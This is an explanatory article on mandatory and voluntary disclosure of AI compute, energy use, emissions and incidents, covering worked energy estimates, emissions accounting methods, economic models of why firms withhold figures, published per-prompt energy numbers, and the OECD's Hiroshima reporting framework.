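# Mandatory and voluntary disclosure of AI compute, energy use and incidents

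## What is disclosed, to whom, and why firms hold back

Disclosure of AI compute, energy use and incidents means that companies that build or run AI systems release information about how much computing and electricity those systems use, the resulting emissions, and what goes wrong when people use them. Disclosure is voluntary when companies choose to publish this information and mandatory when a law or binding order compels them to release it. Some mandatory disclosure goes only to an authority that keeps it from the public, which is called regulator-only reporting. For energy and water, Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) found that no law requires companies to detail many of the AI-related figures people ask for, and that no common standard exists for the figures companies do publish.

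### Three kinds of data and the people who want them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes additional computing. Safety regulators want to know training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do and developers can estimate it before training starts. Several laws therefore use a FLOP threshold to define frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive models.

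Energy data can cover either a whole data centre, whatever runs in it, or the training or use of a single model. Grid planners need the facility-level data, and annual totals are not enough because demand can change suddenly. Meta's Llama 3 paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that when tens of thousands of chips pause together, a data centre's demand can change by tens of megawatts in an instant. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a small scale, with chips swinging between about 15 and 85 per cent of maximum power and dropping each time the system saved its progress. According to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that companies and utilities disclose too little for anyone to project demand reasonably.

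Legislators and neighbours of data centres want facility figures too, since they deal with the power bills, the water use and the diesel generators. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) counted at least 60 state bills on data centres in the United States but found little meaningful change from them. Customers are more likely to ask about the service they buy. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that he expects pressure from consumer brands to achieve more than regulation in the near term. The shareholder advocates at As You Sow (2025) present transparency as a way to reduce uncertainty about future power demand. In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked AI companies to publish the full environmental impact of their systems, as UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency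 Initiative* (2026) reports.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Regulators want incident reports so they can spot recurring failures, other developers want them so they can avoid the same failures, and the public wants to know whether a product has hurt anyone. The definition matters because a company that counts near misses will report more incidents than an equally safe rival that counts only injuries.

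### Whether, to whom and how

The distinction between mandatory and voluntary disclosure combines three questions whose answers can vary independently: whether a company must report, who sees the report, and whether anyone prescribes how to calculate the figures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two laws that both require developers to publish a summary of their training data but differ on the method. California's AB 2013, which covers generative AI, sets no format for the summary, while the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to use an official template.

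Meta voluntarily published training emissions for its Llama 3.1 models, but with so little explanation that a reader, mrchrisadams, asked on the model's public forum how Meta had calculated them (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*). The Berkeley researchers suggested a different approach, in which companies would share anonymised data and keep their trade secrets.

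A legal duty to report mainly affects uptake, which is the share of the companies, sites or models in scope that report. A prescribed method mainly affects comparability, which is the degree to which two reported figures measure the same thing in the same way. A rule can achieve high uptake with almost no comparability, or the reverse. In cross-border disclosure, a common baseline is a minimum set of disclosures that many jurisdictions adopt and can each add to. Equivalence means that one jurisdiction accepts a report made under another's rules as meeting its own.

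### From parameters to gigawatt-hours

To see why method matters so much, take a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard rule of thumb gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. So

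6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI infrastructure, applies the same rule to Chinchilla, an older model that also has 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. The result is 5.88 × 10^23, so two models of the same size can differ tenfold in training compute.

Next, the chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training, but real training runs achieve well under half of that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. At 40 per cent, the hypothetical model needs

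6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 4.4 million chip-hours. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so the chips use about 3.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

A data centre uses more energy than its chips alone. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it cannot fall below 1. Trellis gives fleet averages of 1.09 for Google, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.17 for Microsoft. With a PUE of 1.2, which Morrison and colleagues assumed for one of their clusters, the training run comes to 3.7 GWh.

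Every one of those inputs is open to argument. Here is what happens when one changes and the rest stay put:

| Assumption changed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None (40% utilisation, 700 W, PUE 1.2) | 3.7 GWh |
| Utilisation of 30% | 4.9 GWh |
| Chips draw 600 W | 3.2 GWh |
| PUE of 1.09 | 3.3 GWh |
| Rest of the server included | 5.5 GWh |
| Earlier experiments included | 5.5 GWh |
| Newer chip, 1,000 W and twice as fast | 2.6 GWh |

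The 600 watts is roughly what Morrison and colleagues measured on H100s during active training. They also found that failed runs and trial experiments added about 50 per cent to the final run's impact, which most developers leave out. The server line relies on *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which found that AI chips account for about two-thirds of a server's power, though on an older generation of hardware. The 1,000 watts is the rating of Nvidia's B200 in *The 1/W Law* (2026), and "twice as fast" is an assumption for illustration. Doubling the speed also halves the chip-hours in that last line, so a chip-hour figure means little unless the developer names the chip.

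One model's estimated energy use is 2.7 GWh assuming 43 per cent utilisation, 600-watt chips and a PUE of 1.09, but about 11 GWh assuming 30 per cent utilisation and counting whole servers and earlier experiments. These assumptions change the estimate by a factor of four without any false reporting.

Llama 3.1 70B is a real model close to this one, with 70 billion parameters and "15T+" training tokens. Meta reports 7.0 million H100 hours for it, not 4.4 million. Either utilisation was nearer 25 per cent or the hours include work beyond the main run. An outsider's energy estimate based on the model's size and data would have been more than a third too low.

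### One electricity bill, two emissions figures

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy they buy, and scope 3 covers those from the rest of their value chain, including chip manufacturing. The electricity used for training mostly falls under scope 2, for which the accounting rules call for two figures.

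The rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard-setter founded by the World Resources Institute and a business council. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that its 2015 guidance requires companies to count scope 2 emissions using two methods. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions, while the market-based method uses the power contracts and certificates the company has bought.

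Suppose the 3.7 GWh run takes place in Iowa, where Morrison and colleagues put the grid average at 0.352 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The location-based figure is about 1,300 tonnes. If the developer has bought wind certificates for every kilowatt-hour, its market-based figure is zero, even though the same power stations ran. Meta reports this pattern for Llama 3.1 70B, with a location-based figure of 2,040 tonnes and a market-based figure of 0.

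The gap is smaller for a whole company but still very large. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent Alphabet lists 15.1 million tonnes of location-based scope 2 emissions for 2025 and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions. The location-based figure is nearly fifteen times the market-based one in North America but only about a fifth higher in Asia Pacific, presumably because Alphabet holds fewer clean-power contracts there. A scope 2 figure is therefore almost useless for comparison unless the method is named. Amazon's latest environmental report gave a 34 per cent increase in scope 2 emissions but, according to Trellis, did not name the method.

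The market-based method is in dispute. It now allows annual matching, so a certificate for solar power at noon can cover a data centre's consumption at midnight. A proposed revision would have required large companies to match their consumption hour by hour with purchased power that could plausibly reach them. Supporters said this would tie claims to when and where companies use electricity. Opponents replied that the method records a company's purchases, which need no physical link to its consumption. GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses and found low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. In July 2026 its standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches. GHG Protocol (2026) also plans to merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, with a consultation in the second quarter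 of 2027. If the final text includes more than one approach, market-based figures could become harder to compare.

### Why silence should not pay, and why it does

A well-known argument is that none of this needs a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal their quality voluntarily because customers treat silence as bad news. This process, called unravelling, requires that disclosure costs nothing, that customers can verify what a firm tells them, and that everyone knows the firm has the information.

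Suppose four firms sell an AI service. If customers knew how much energy each one used, they would pay 110 for firm A's service, 80 for B's, 40 for C's and 30 for D's. If no firm publishes its energy use, customers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, 65. Firm A can get 110 by publishing, so it does. Customers now know that a silent firm is not A, and they pay the average of the other three, 50. That makes publishing worthwhile for B. The average of the last two is 35, so C publishes as well. Customers then know that the only silent firm is D, and they pay it 30, the same as if it had published.

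If disclosure costs each firm 15, because rivals learn something useful from the figures, A and B still publish, netting 95 and 65. C stays silent alongside D because it would net only 25 by publishing, compared with 35 by staying silent. If the cost rises to 65, even A, the best of the four, stays silent. Robert Verrecchia published this model in 1983. In it, a firm discloses only if its quality is above some threshold, and Zhu, in lecture slides on the model, attributes the threshold to the cost of disclosure. She adds that if the cost falls over time, the threshold falls too, which might explain why firms release some figures late. When a firm stays silent in this model, customers cannot tell whether it is bad or just not good enough for disclosure to be worth the cost.

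AI companies do cite costs of this kind. Gamazaychikov attributed their reluctance to competition and to their being public companies. Ernst & Young record that Alphabet combines two categories of scope 3 emissions "for business confidentiality purposes". A rival could infer a good deal about the cost of serving a model from its energy use per request, and could use training compute to infer how large the next model will be.

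Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. His explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. If the four firms face no disclosure cost and each has only an even chance of having measured its energy use, a silent firm may be any of the four without data, or it may be C or D hiding a poor result. Those six cases are equally likely, and their average value is (110 + 80 + 40 + 30 + 40 + 30) ÷ 6 = 55. C, worth 40, therefore does better by staying silent, because outsiders cannot distinguish it from firms that never measured.

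An AI developer's claim that it doesn't have a figure is often believable, since a developer that rents its chips may never see the data centre's meter. Morrison and colleagues had to get their PUE values from their data centre providers, and found that Nvidia releases no figures for the emissions from making its chips. The problem is worse for incidents, because an outsider who sees no reports cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or somebody decided not to report. A company with a clean record has no easy way to prove it, and the company that looks hardest for incidents may well report the most.

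The theory fits the large companies' behavior reasonably well when each metric is considered separately. According to Axios, Amazon publishes the best water-efficiency figure of the big four but does not publish its total electricity use. Google publishes no company-wide water-efficiency figure, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimates from Google's own data that it would rank last. Google says it withholds the figure because a global average would mask its local approach to water risk, which may also be true.

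The two failures call for different remedies. If firms fear their competitors, regulator-only reporting or anonymised data can make disclosure less risky. If they can plausibly claim not to know, a duty to measure and keep records removes that excuse. Neither remedy changes the fact that a firm weighs only its own gains and losses. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (2026) describes work by three Vanderbilt University scholars who argue that energy disclosure would sharpen competition and make data centres more efficient without slowing AI down. Even if they are right, each firm might still prefer to keep quiet, since a grid planner who benefits from better data doesn't pay the firm for it.

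### What has to happen after a rule passes

A legal duty can, in principle, make a reluctant firm disclose. But the disclosure changes something only if someone specifies the right figure, companies report it, someone checks it, readers understand it, and someone acts on it. Shen and colleagues group the ways this can fail into three fallacies. They write about training-data transparency, but much of their argument also applies to disclosure of compute, energy use and incidents.

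A mismatch between a policy's goal and the information it requires has been called a specification gap. For example, a summary saying that the training data include copyrighted works doesn't help a writer find out whether a developer used her book. She would need to be able to query the dataset. Energy rules can fail in the same way. A company's annual electricity total is of little use to a planner who needs the peak load at one site, and of no use to a regulator who needs a FLOP count.

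Enforcement falls short both in making firms report and in checking what they report. Shen and colleagues point out that American agencies have poorly policed nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Honest disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright claims that cost far more, so breaking the disclosure rule may be cheaper. Companies face much the same calculation when deciding whether to report an incident that could end in a lawsuit.

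Electricity use should be easier to check than training data, because meters and utility bills record it, whereas nobody can reliably reconstruct a dataset from the finished model. But Alphabet estimates consumption from floor area where it lacks actual data, and Ernst & Young gave Alphabet's figures only limited assurance, which involves substantially less work than a full examination. Brookings cites MIT research in which companies with independent assurance cut their emissions by 7.5 per cent a year, though companies already planning cuts may be the ones that hire auditors.

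An impact gap exists when accurate information reaches people but nothing changes. American home buyers face 50 different disclosure forms, yet predatory lending persists. Customers also need an alternative to switch to, and they have none if every good model has the same fault. Companies can also respond to a rule's wording instead of its purpose. After the United States made sesame a compulsory allergen label, more foods listed it, because producers run less risk by over-reporting it. Shen and colleagues recommend that each rule have one clear objective and a standard format, and that it be written for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who have time to interpret the figures. De Vries-Gao already interprets such figures for data centres, including Google's water efficiency, which few of its customers would have worked out themselves.

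## Energy and compute figures that AI developers publish by choice

Academics and journalists can only interpret what developers release, and most developers release very little about individual models. Google and Microsoft publish company-wide emissions, but tech companies' reports generally don't list AI separately, as Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had not published a carbon report before a California legal deadline in November 2026.

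### How many developers report

The most detailed count comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers of large general-purpose models and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently, and companies could contest the results.

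Nine of the indicators concern computing and its environmental impact. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, got credit for disclosing the compute, energy and water used in the final training run. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on all nine indicators. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI scored one point each, for naming their provider. Amazon's and Google's answers were already well known because both companies run their own clouds.

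Two out of 13 may overstate how much the industry discloses. A company could earn a point by saying that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that held it, so a full score doesn't guarantee nine published numbers. The two companies with full scores also train fairly cheap models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer gave $7–8 million for its own. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most opaque about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute, so the share disclosing fully would be far lower if it were weighted by compute.

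In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because the team replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged. The fall in the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, is better evidence. Some of that fall comes from inviting different companies, but Anthropic and Mistral both filed in 2024 and did not in 2025.

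AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, filed in both 2024 and 2025 but gave its training compute, energy use and emissions only in 2024. It reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP, 570 to 760 megawatt-hours and 2 to 300 tonnes, respectively. The emissions range was not much use because it implies about 4 to about 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, roughly the range from a nearly carbon-free supply to a grid that burns a lot of gas or coal.

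Among the large American technology companies in the index, only Meta published anything on the environmental impact of training its flagship model. For Llama 4, it reported location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes and, as with Llama 3.1, market-based emissions of 0. The zero covers only electricity, not chip manufacturing. Because Meta publishes both figures, readers can use the location-based one. Comparing Llama 4 with its predecessors is harder. Morrison and colleagues found that Meta used the American average grid for Llama 1, did not state its assumption for Llama 2 and switched to regional grids for Llama 3.

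*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) sorted 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 into three groups. Models had direct disclosure if the developer reported energy or emissions, indirect disclosure if it released training compute or the model's weights (the trained parameters), from which outsiders could make an estimate, and no disclosure otherwise. Between 2010 and 2018, no developer disclosed directly and 17 per cent of models had indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked at 10 per cent of the models released in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

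Counting models gives obscure and popular ones equal weight, so the same team also looked at usage, using May 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. Models with no disclosure handled 84 per cent of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14 per cent, and those with direct disclosure 2 per cent. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. OpenRouter doesn't cover the companies' own chatbot apps, where closed models dominate, so the share of all AI use that involves models with no disclosure is probably higher than 84 per cent.

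Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, added a field for training emissions in 2022. According to *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), less than 0.2 per cent of the site's repositories use it. The rate among models that somebody actually trained must be higher, because many of the site's more than two million models are copies, format conversions or compressed versions that involved no new training.

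Wang and colleagues estimated the emissions from training the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. They used developers' own emissions or energy figures where these existed. For the other models, they estimated the training compute and converted it into electricity and then emissions, using assumptions about the chips, the data centre and the local grid. The total was about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000, which is a large uncertainty (40 per cent) for the most open part of the industry.

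The lack of published data also lets unreliable figures spread. One widely repeated claim is that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent Alphabet, that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The 3 Wh figure came from combining that remark with Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search, from a 2009 blog post. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that the team examined in April 2025, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and only five called for caution or more transparency.

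### Three figures for one prompt

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Mistral and Google each published a figure of their own. Google's is the best documented. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power going into the machines that serve the Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025 they found

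0.14 (AI chips) + 0.06 (host processors and memory) + 0.02 (idle machines) + 0.02 (cooling and other overhead) = 0.24 Wh.

Many benchmarks exclude the idle machines kept ready for surges in demand. When the team imitated a typical benchmark by counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, it got 0.10 Wh. Even the fuller figure excludes training, data storage, external networks and the user's device.

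The 0.24 Wh figure is a "median" in an unusual sense. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. They chose this measure because a small share of prompts, such as very long ones, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a simple average. It suits a description of a typical user's prompt but is poorly suited to estimating how much electricity Gemini uses, because that total includes the energy-intensive prompts.

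Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) depends on which emissions factor is applied to the electricity. The team multiplied 0.24 Wh by a market-based factor of 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour to get 0.023 grams, then added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. The same paper gives a location-based factor of 345 grams, which would raise the electricity emissions to 0.083 grams and the total to 0.093 grams, about three times the published figure.

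Google published its energy use per prompt but not the total energy use and number of prompts it needed to calculate it. It compared the energy used by one prompt to watching television for nine seconds. The Decoder, an AI news site, called the comparison classic PR because the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons of water, or roughly 0.3 millilitres. He didn't say which models the average covers, whether it includes image generation, or whether the energy includes idle machines and cooling. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a real number but found much missing from it. In Google's breakdown, total energy is 1.72 times the energy used by the chips. If OpenAI counted only chips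 and has similar overheads, its full figure would be about 0.58 Wh.

Mistral, a French developer, carried out a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, but no figure in watt-hours. Unlike the other two companies, Mistral also published a figure for training, 20,400 tonnes of CO2e. Confusingly, Mistral labels this the footprint of training but describes it as the position "after 18 months of usage".

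Mistral's study covers the most, including hardware manufacturing. Carbone 4 reports that manufacturing accounts for a significant share of the footprint, but little data exists on it. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making its AI chips and calls the whole study a first approximation.

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g, market-based | Not given | 1.14 g, location-based |
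| Water | 0.26 ml | About 0.3 ml | 45 ml |
| Which prompt | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | "Average" ChatGPT query | 400-token reply from Le Chat |
| Idle machines | Counted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cooling | Counted | Not stated | Counted |
| Making the hardware | Counted in emissions | Not stated | Counted |
| Training | Left out | Not stated | Separate figure |
| Total number of prompts | Not given | Not given | Not given |

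Based on the companies' published figures, a reply from Mistral's Le Chat causes 38 times the emissions of a Google Gemini prompt. Using location-based emissions for Google reduces the ratio to about 12. The remaining difference could come from the models, the length of the replies, the local grids or how each company accounts for hardware, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each contributes.

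The water figures are even further apart. Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 millilitres per Gemini prompt as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including Mistral's 45 millilitres. But Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral included upstream impacts such as making the servers. Google's figure also leaves out the water that power stations evaporate. For this, Morrison and colleagues used 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour at their Texas site and 3.10 at their Iowa site. At those rates, generating the electricity for a Gemini prompt would consume another 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres, making Google's figure two to four times as high.

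### The same tasks on the same chips

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's AI Energy Score compares models fairly by running them all through the same tasks on the same hardware, Nvidia H100 chips. It records the chips' energy use and gives each model a star rating.

Its most important finding is that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, use far more energy than models without reasoning. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used 30 times as much on average in the December 2025 results, and that some used 150 to 700 times as much as the base model they derive from. The main reason is that reasoning models can generate several hundred times as many tokens for the same question.

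The Score is better for comparing models than for estimating how much energy they use in practice. Its test processes one prompt at a time, whereas a commercial service processes many together, which spreads the energy of each pass through the model across them. The Score therefore probably overstates energy per prompt, as Elsworth and colleagues argue, although it also leaves out the energy used by cooling and idle machines. They cite two benchmarks whose figures for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, differ sixfold, at about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Even the ranking may be unfair to models designed to run in large batches.

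Coverage is a bigger problem, because testing a model this way requires a copy of it. Closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can therefore appear only if their owners take part. A legal duty, such as the proposed EU energy label for AI, could bring them in.

Outsiders can only estimate the energy use of closed models indirectly. A September 2026 version of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model with the open models that perform most like it, measures the open models' energy use on known hardware, and infers the closed model's energy use from those measurements. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* published some of the results in November 2026. The second column is for agentic sessions, in which a model spends an hour or two on a multi-step job.

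| Model | Ordinary chat | Agentic session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 Wh | 76.2 Wh |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 1.36 Wh | 42.7 Wh |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 Wh | 5.29 Wh |

These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, and at Google's fleet average of 1.09 every estimate would be a quarter lower. The dashboard also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, although, according to VTC News, Claude Sonnet writes nearly 60 per cent more than Claude Opus. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba could correct these assumptions, but they did not respond when Bloomberg asked them about the results.

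Still, an agentic session uses so much more electricity than a chat that a median can hide most of the total. Developers don't publish the proportions of each type of request, so the ones in this example are invented. Of 100 requests to an assistant, 90 are short chats at 0.24 Wh each, nine are reasoning queries at 30 times that (7.2 Wh), and one is an agentic session at 76 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.6 Wh, nearly seven times higher, and the agentic session accounts for almost half of the total. If agentic sessions rise to five and short chats fall to 86, total energy use nearly triples while the median stays the same.

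OpenAI's average would be more useful than a median if the public knew what it covered. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per request, that comes to about 310 GWh a year. They also cite an outside estimate of 18 Wh for a medium-length prompt to GPT-5, a reasoning-enabled model that OpenAI released after Altman's post. At that rate, the total would be about 16,400 GWh a year, enough to power more than a million American homes. The actual total depends on how requests are divided among models.

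### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can argue that voluntary figures keep up with changes in AI better than mandatory reports would, but voluntary figures also go out of date. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, so an annual filing might have been badly out of date by the time anyone read it. Yet in November 2026, newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on the energy use of chatbots, and VTC News were still quoting Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per median prompt from May 2025.

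The 33-fold fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh reported in the press. Google published no such figure then, but did so once it had one that Elsworth and colleagues could describe as "substantially lower than many public estimates". Dean, Google's chief scientist, explained the release by the lack of thorough data and the growing importance of efficiency, but both reasons also applied a year earlier. The measurements may not have been ready then, but the timing is also consistent with firms disclosing only when the result is good enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

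The argument that methods are still changing is stronger. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that the lack of an agreed method may have discouraged developers from publishing, and Mistral's difficulty in accounting for chip manufacturing shows how much even a careful developer has to guess. This guesswork is a reason to publish the inputs along with the result. A developer can state its chip-hours, PUE or number of prompts without an international standard. Morrison and colleagues, working largely at a non-profit institute, logged power at sub-second intervals and published the energy used in development as well as in the final runs.

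Mistral AI proposes that disclosing the total impact of training a model and the added impact of each use "could be mandatory". Disclosing the share of the model's life-cycle impact that comes from use would be optional. Adding this third figure to the other two would let readers estimate roughly how many replies the model had given, and therefore the size of the business.

Commercial sensitivity is the hardest argument to test. One company that declined to take part in the Transparency Index said such transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM and Writer published what their models cost. But none of the three competes to train the largest models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may see it as a core competitive advantage, and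 OpenAI could well lose more than IBM by revealing its training compute.

Reporting such figures only to regulators would protect them, but it would also keep them from the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews the public reporting of 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly move information out of public view, where it can't build public trust. Much of the missing information also isn't sensitive. For example, OpenAI could say whether its 0.34 Wh figure includes cooling without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

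## Shared international templates: the Hiroshima reports and the OECD incident format

Google, OpenAI and Mistral each decided what to publish about a single prompt, which is partly why their figures are hard to compare. A common form could fix that without a law. The most ambitious attempt at one is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has run the framework since February 2025. But the framework's questions are mostly about policies and procedures, and hardly any call for a number.

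### What companies fill in

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), any organisation that develops or deploys "advanced AI systems" may file a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to be in none of these groups. The OECD's definition of an advanced system covers any machine that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, so it includes spam filters as well as frontier models. A Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP have both filed reports.

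The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics from risk evaluation and security to watermarking and the UN's development goals. Several questions concern incidents, but none asks how many a company has had, and none asks for training compute, electricity use or emissions. The one question on environmental risk asks what research or investment a company is pursuing to reduce "socio-economic and/or environmental risks", so a company can answer it without mentioning energy. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with research on the economic effects of AI. Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* cites a study of the life-cycle emissions of its AI chips.

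The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and file again every year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. It checks that the filer is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true. It may delist a company for false answers, though someone else would probably have to discover them. The OECD also warns that filing does not amount to compliance or equivalence with any other framework, so companies must still file any reports they owe to regulators.

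### Sixty reports from 44 organisations

At the end of November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 on the original form and 35 on a second version launched that May. Sixteen organisations had used both.

| Country | First 19 reports (spring 2025) | All 25 on the original form | 35 on the second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 10 |
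| Canada | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Japan had the most filers in the first round (University of Tokyo, 2026), and France went from none to ten in the second. Japan held the G7 presidency when the process began, and France held it when the OECD launched the second version in Paris. Companies seem to file when their own government is promoting the form.

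OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have filed reports, but Meta and xAI never have. IBM and Writer haven't either, although they are the two companies with full marks for compute and energy in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company's openness on one form doesn't reliably predict whether it will fill in another. Alibaba and DeepSeek are presumably ineligible because they are Chinese companies.

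When the second version of the form came out, OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report in the register. Mistral was missing, as was Amazon, whose only report dates from October 2025. Nine of the 25 original filers had gone more than a year without filing a new report, which is grounds for delisting, but their old reports were still in the register. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the form had filed one.

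Nobody can calculate the framework's uptake rate, because nobody has listed the organisations in scope. Forty-four is a respectable number if the aim is to include some of the leading developers, but far too few to cover everyone who meets the OECD's definition.

### What the answers contain

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as AI developers, six mainly as deployers, and the rest somewhere in between. Two organisations' answers to the same question may therefore describe quite different things.

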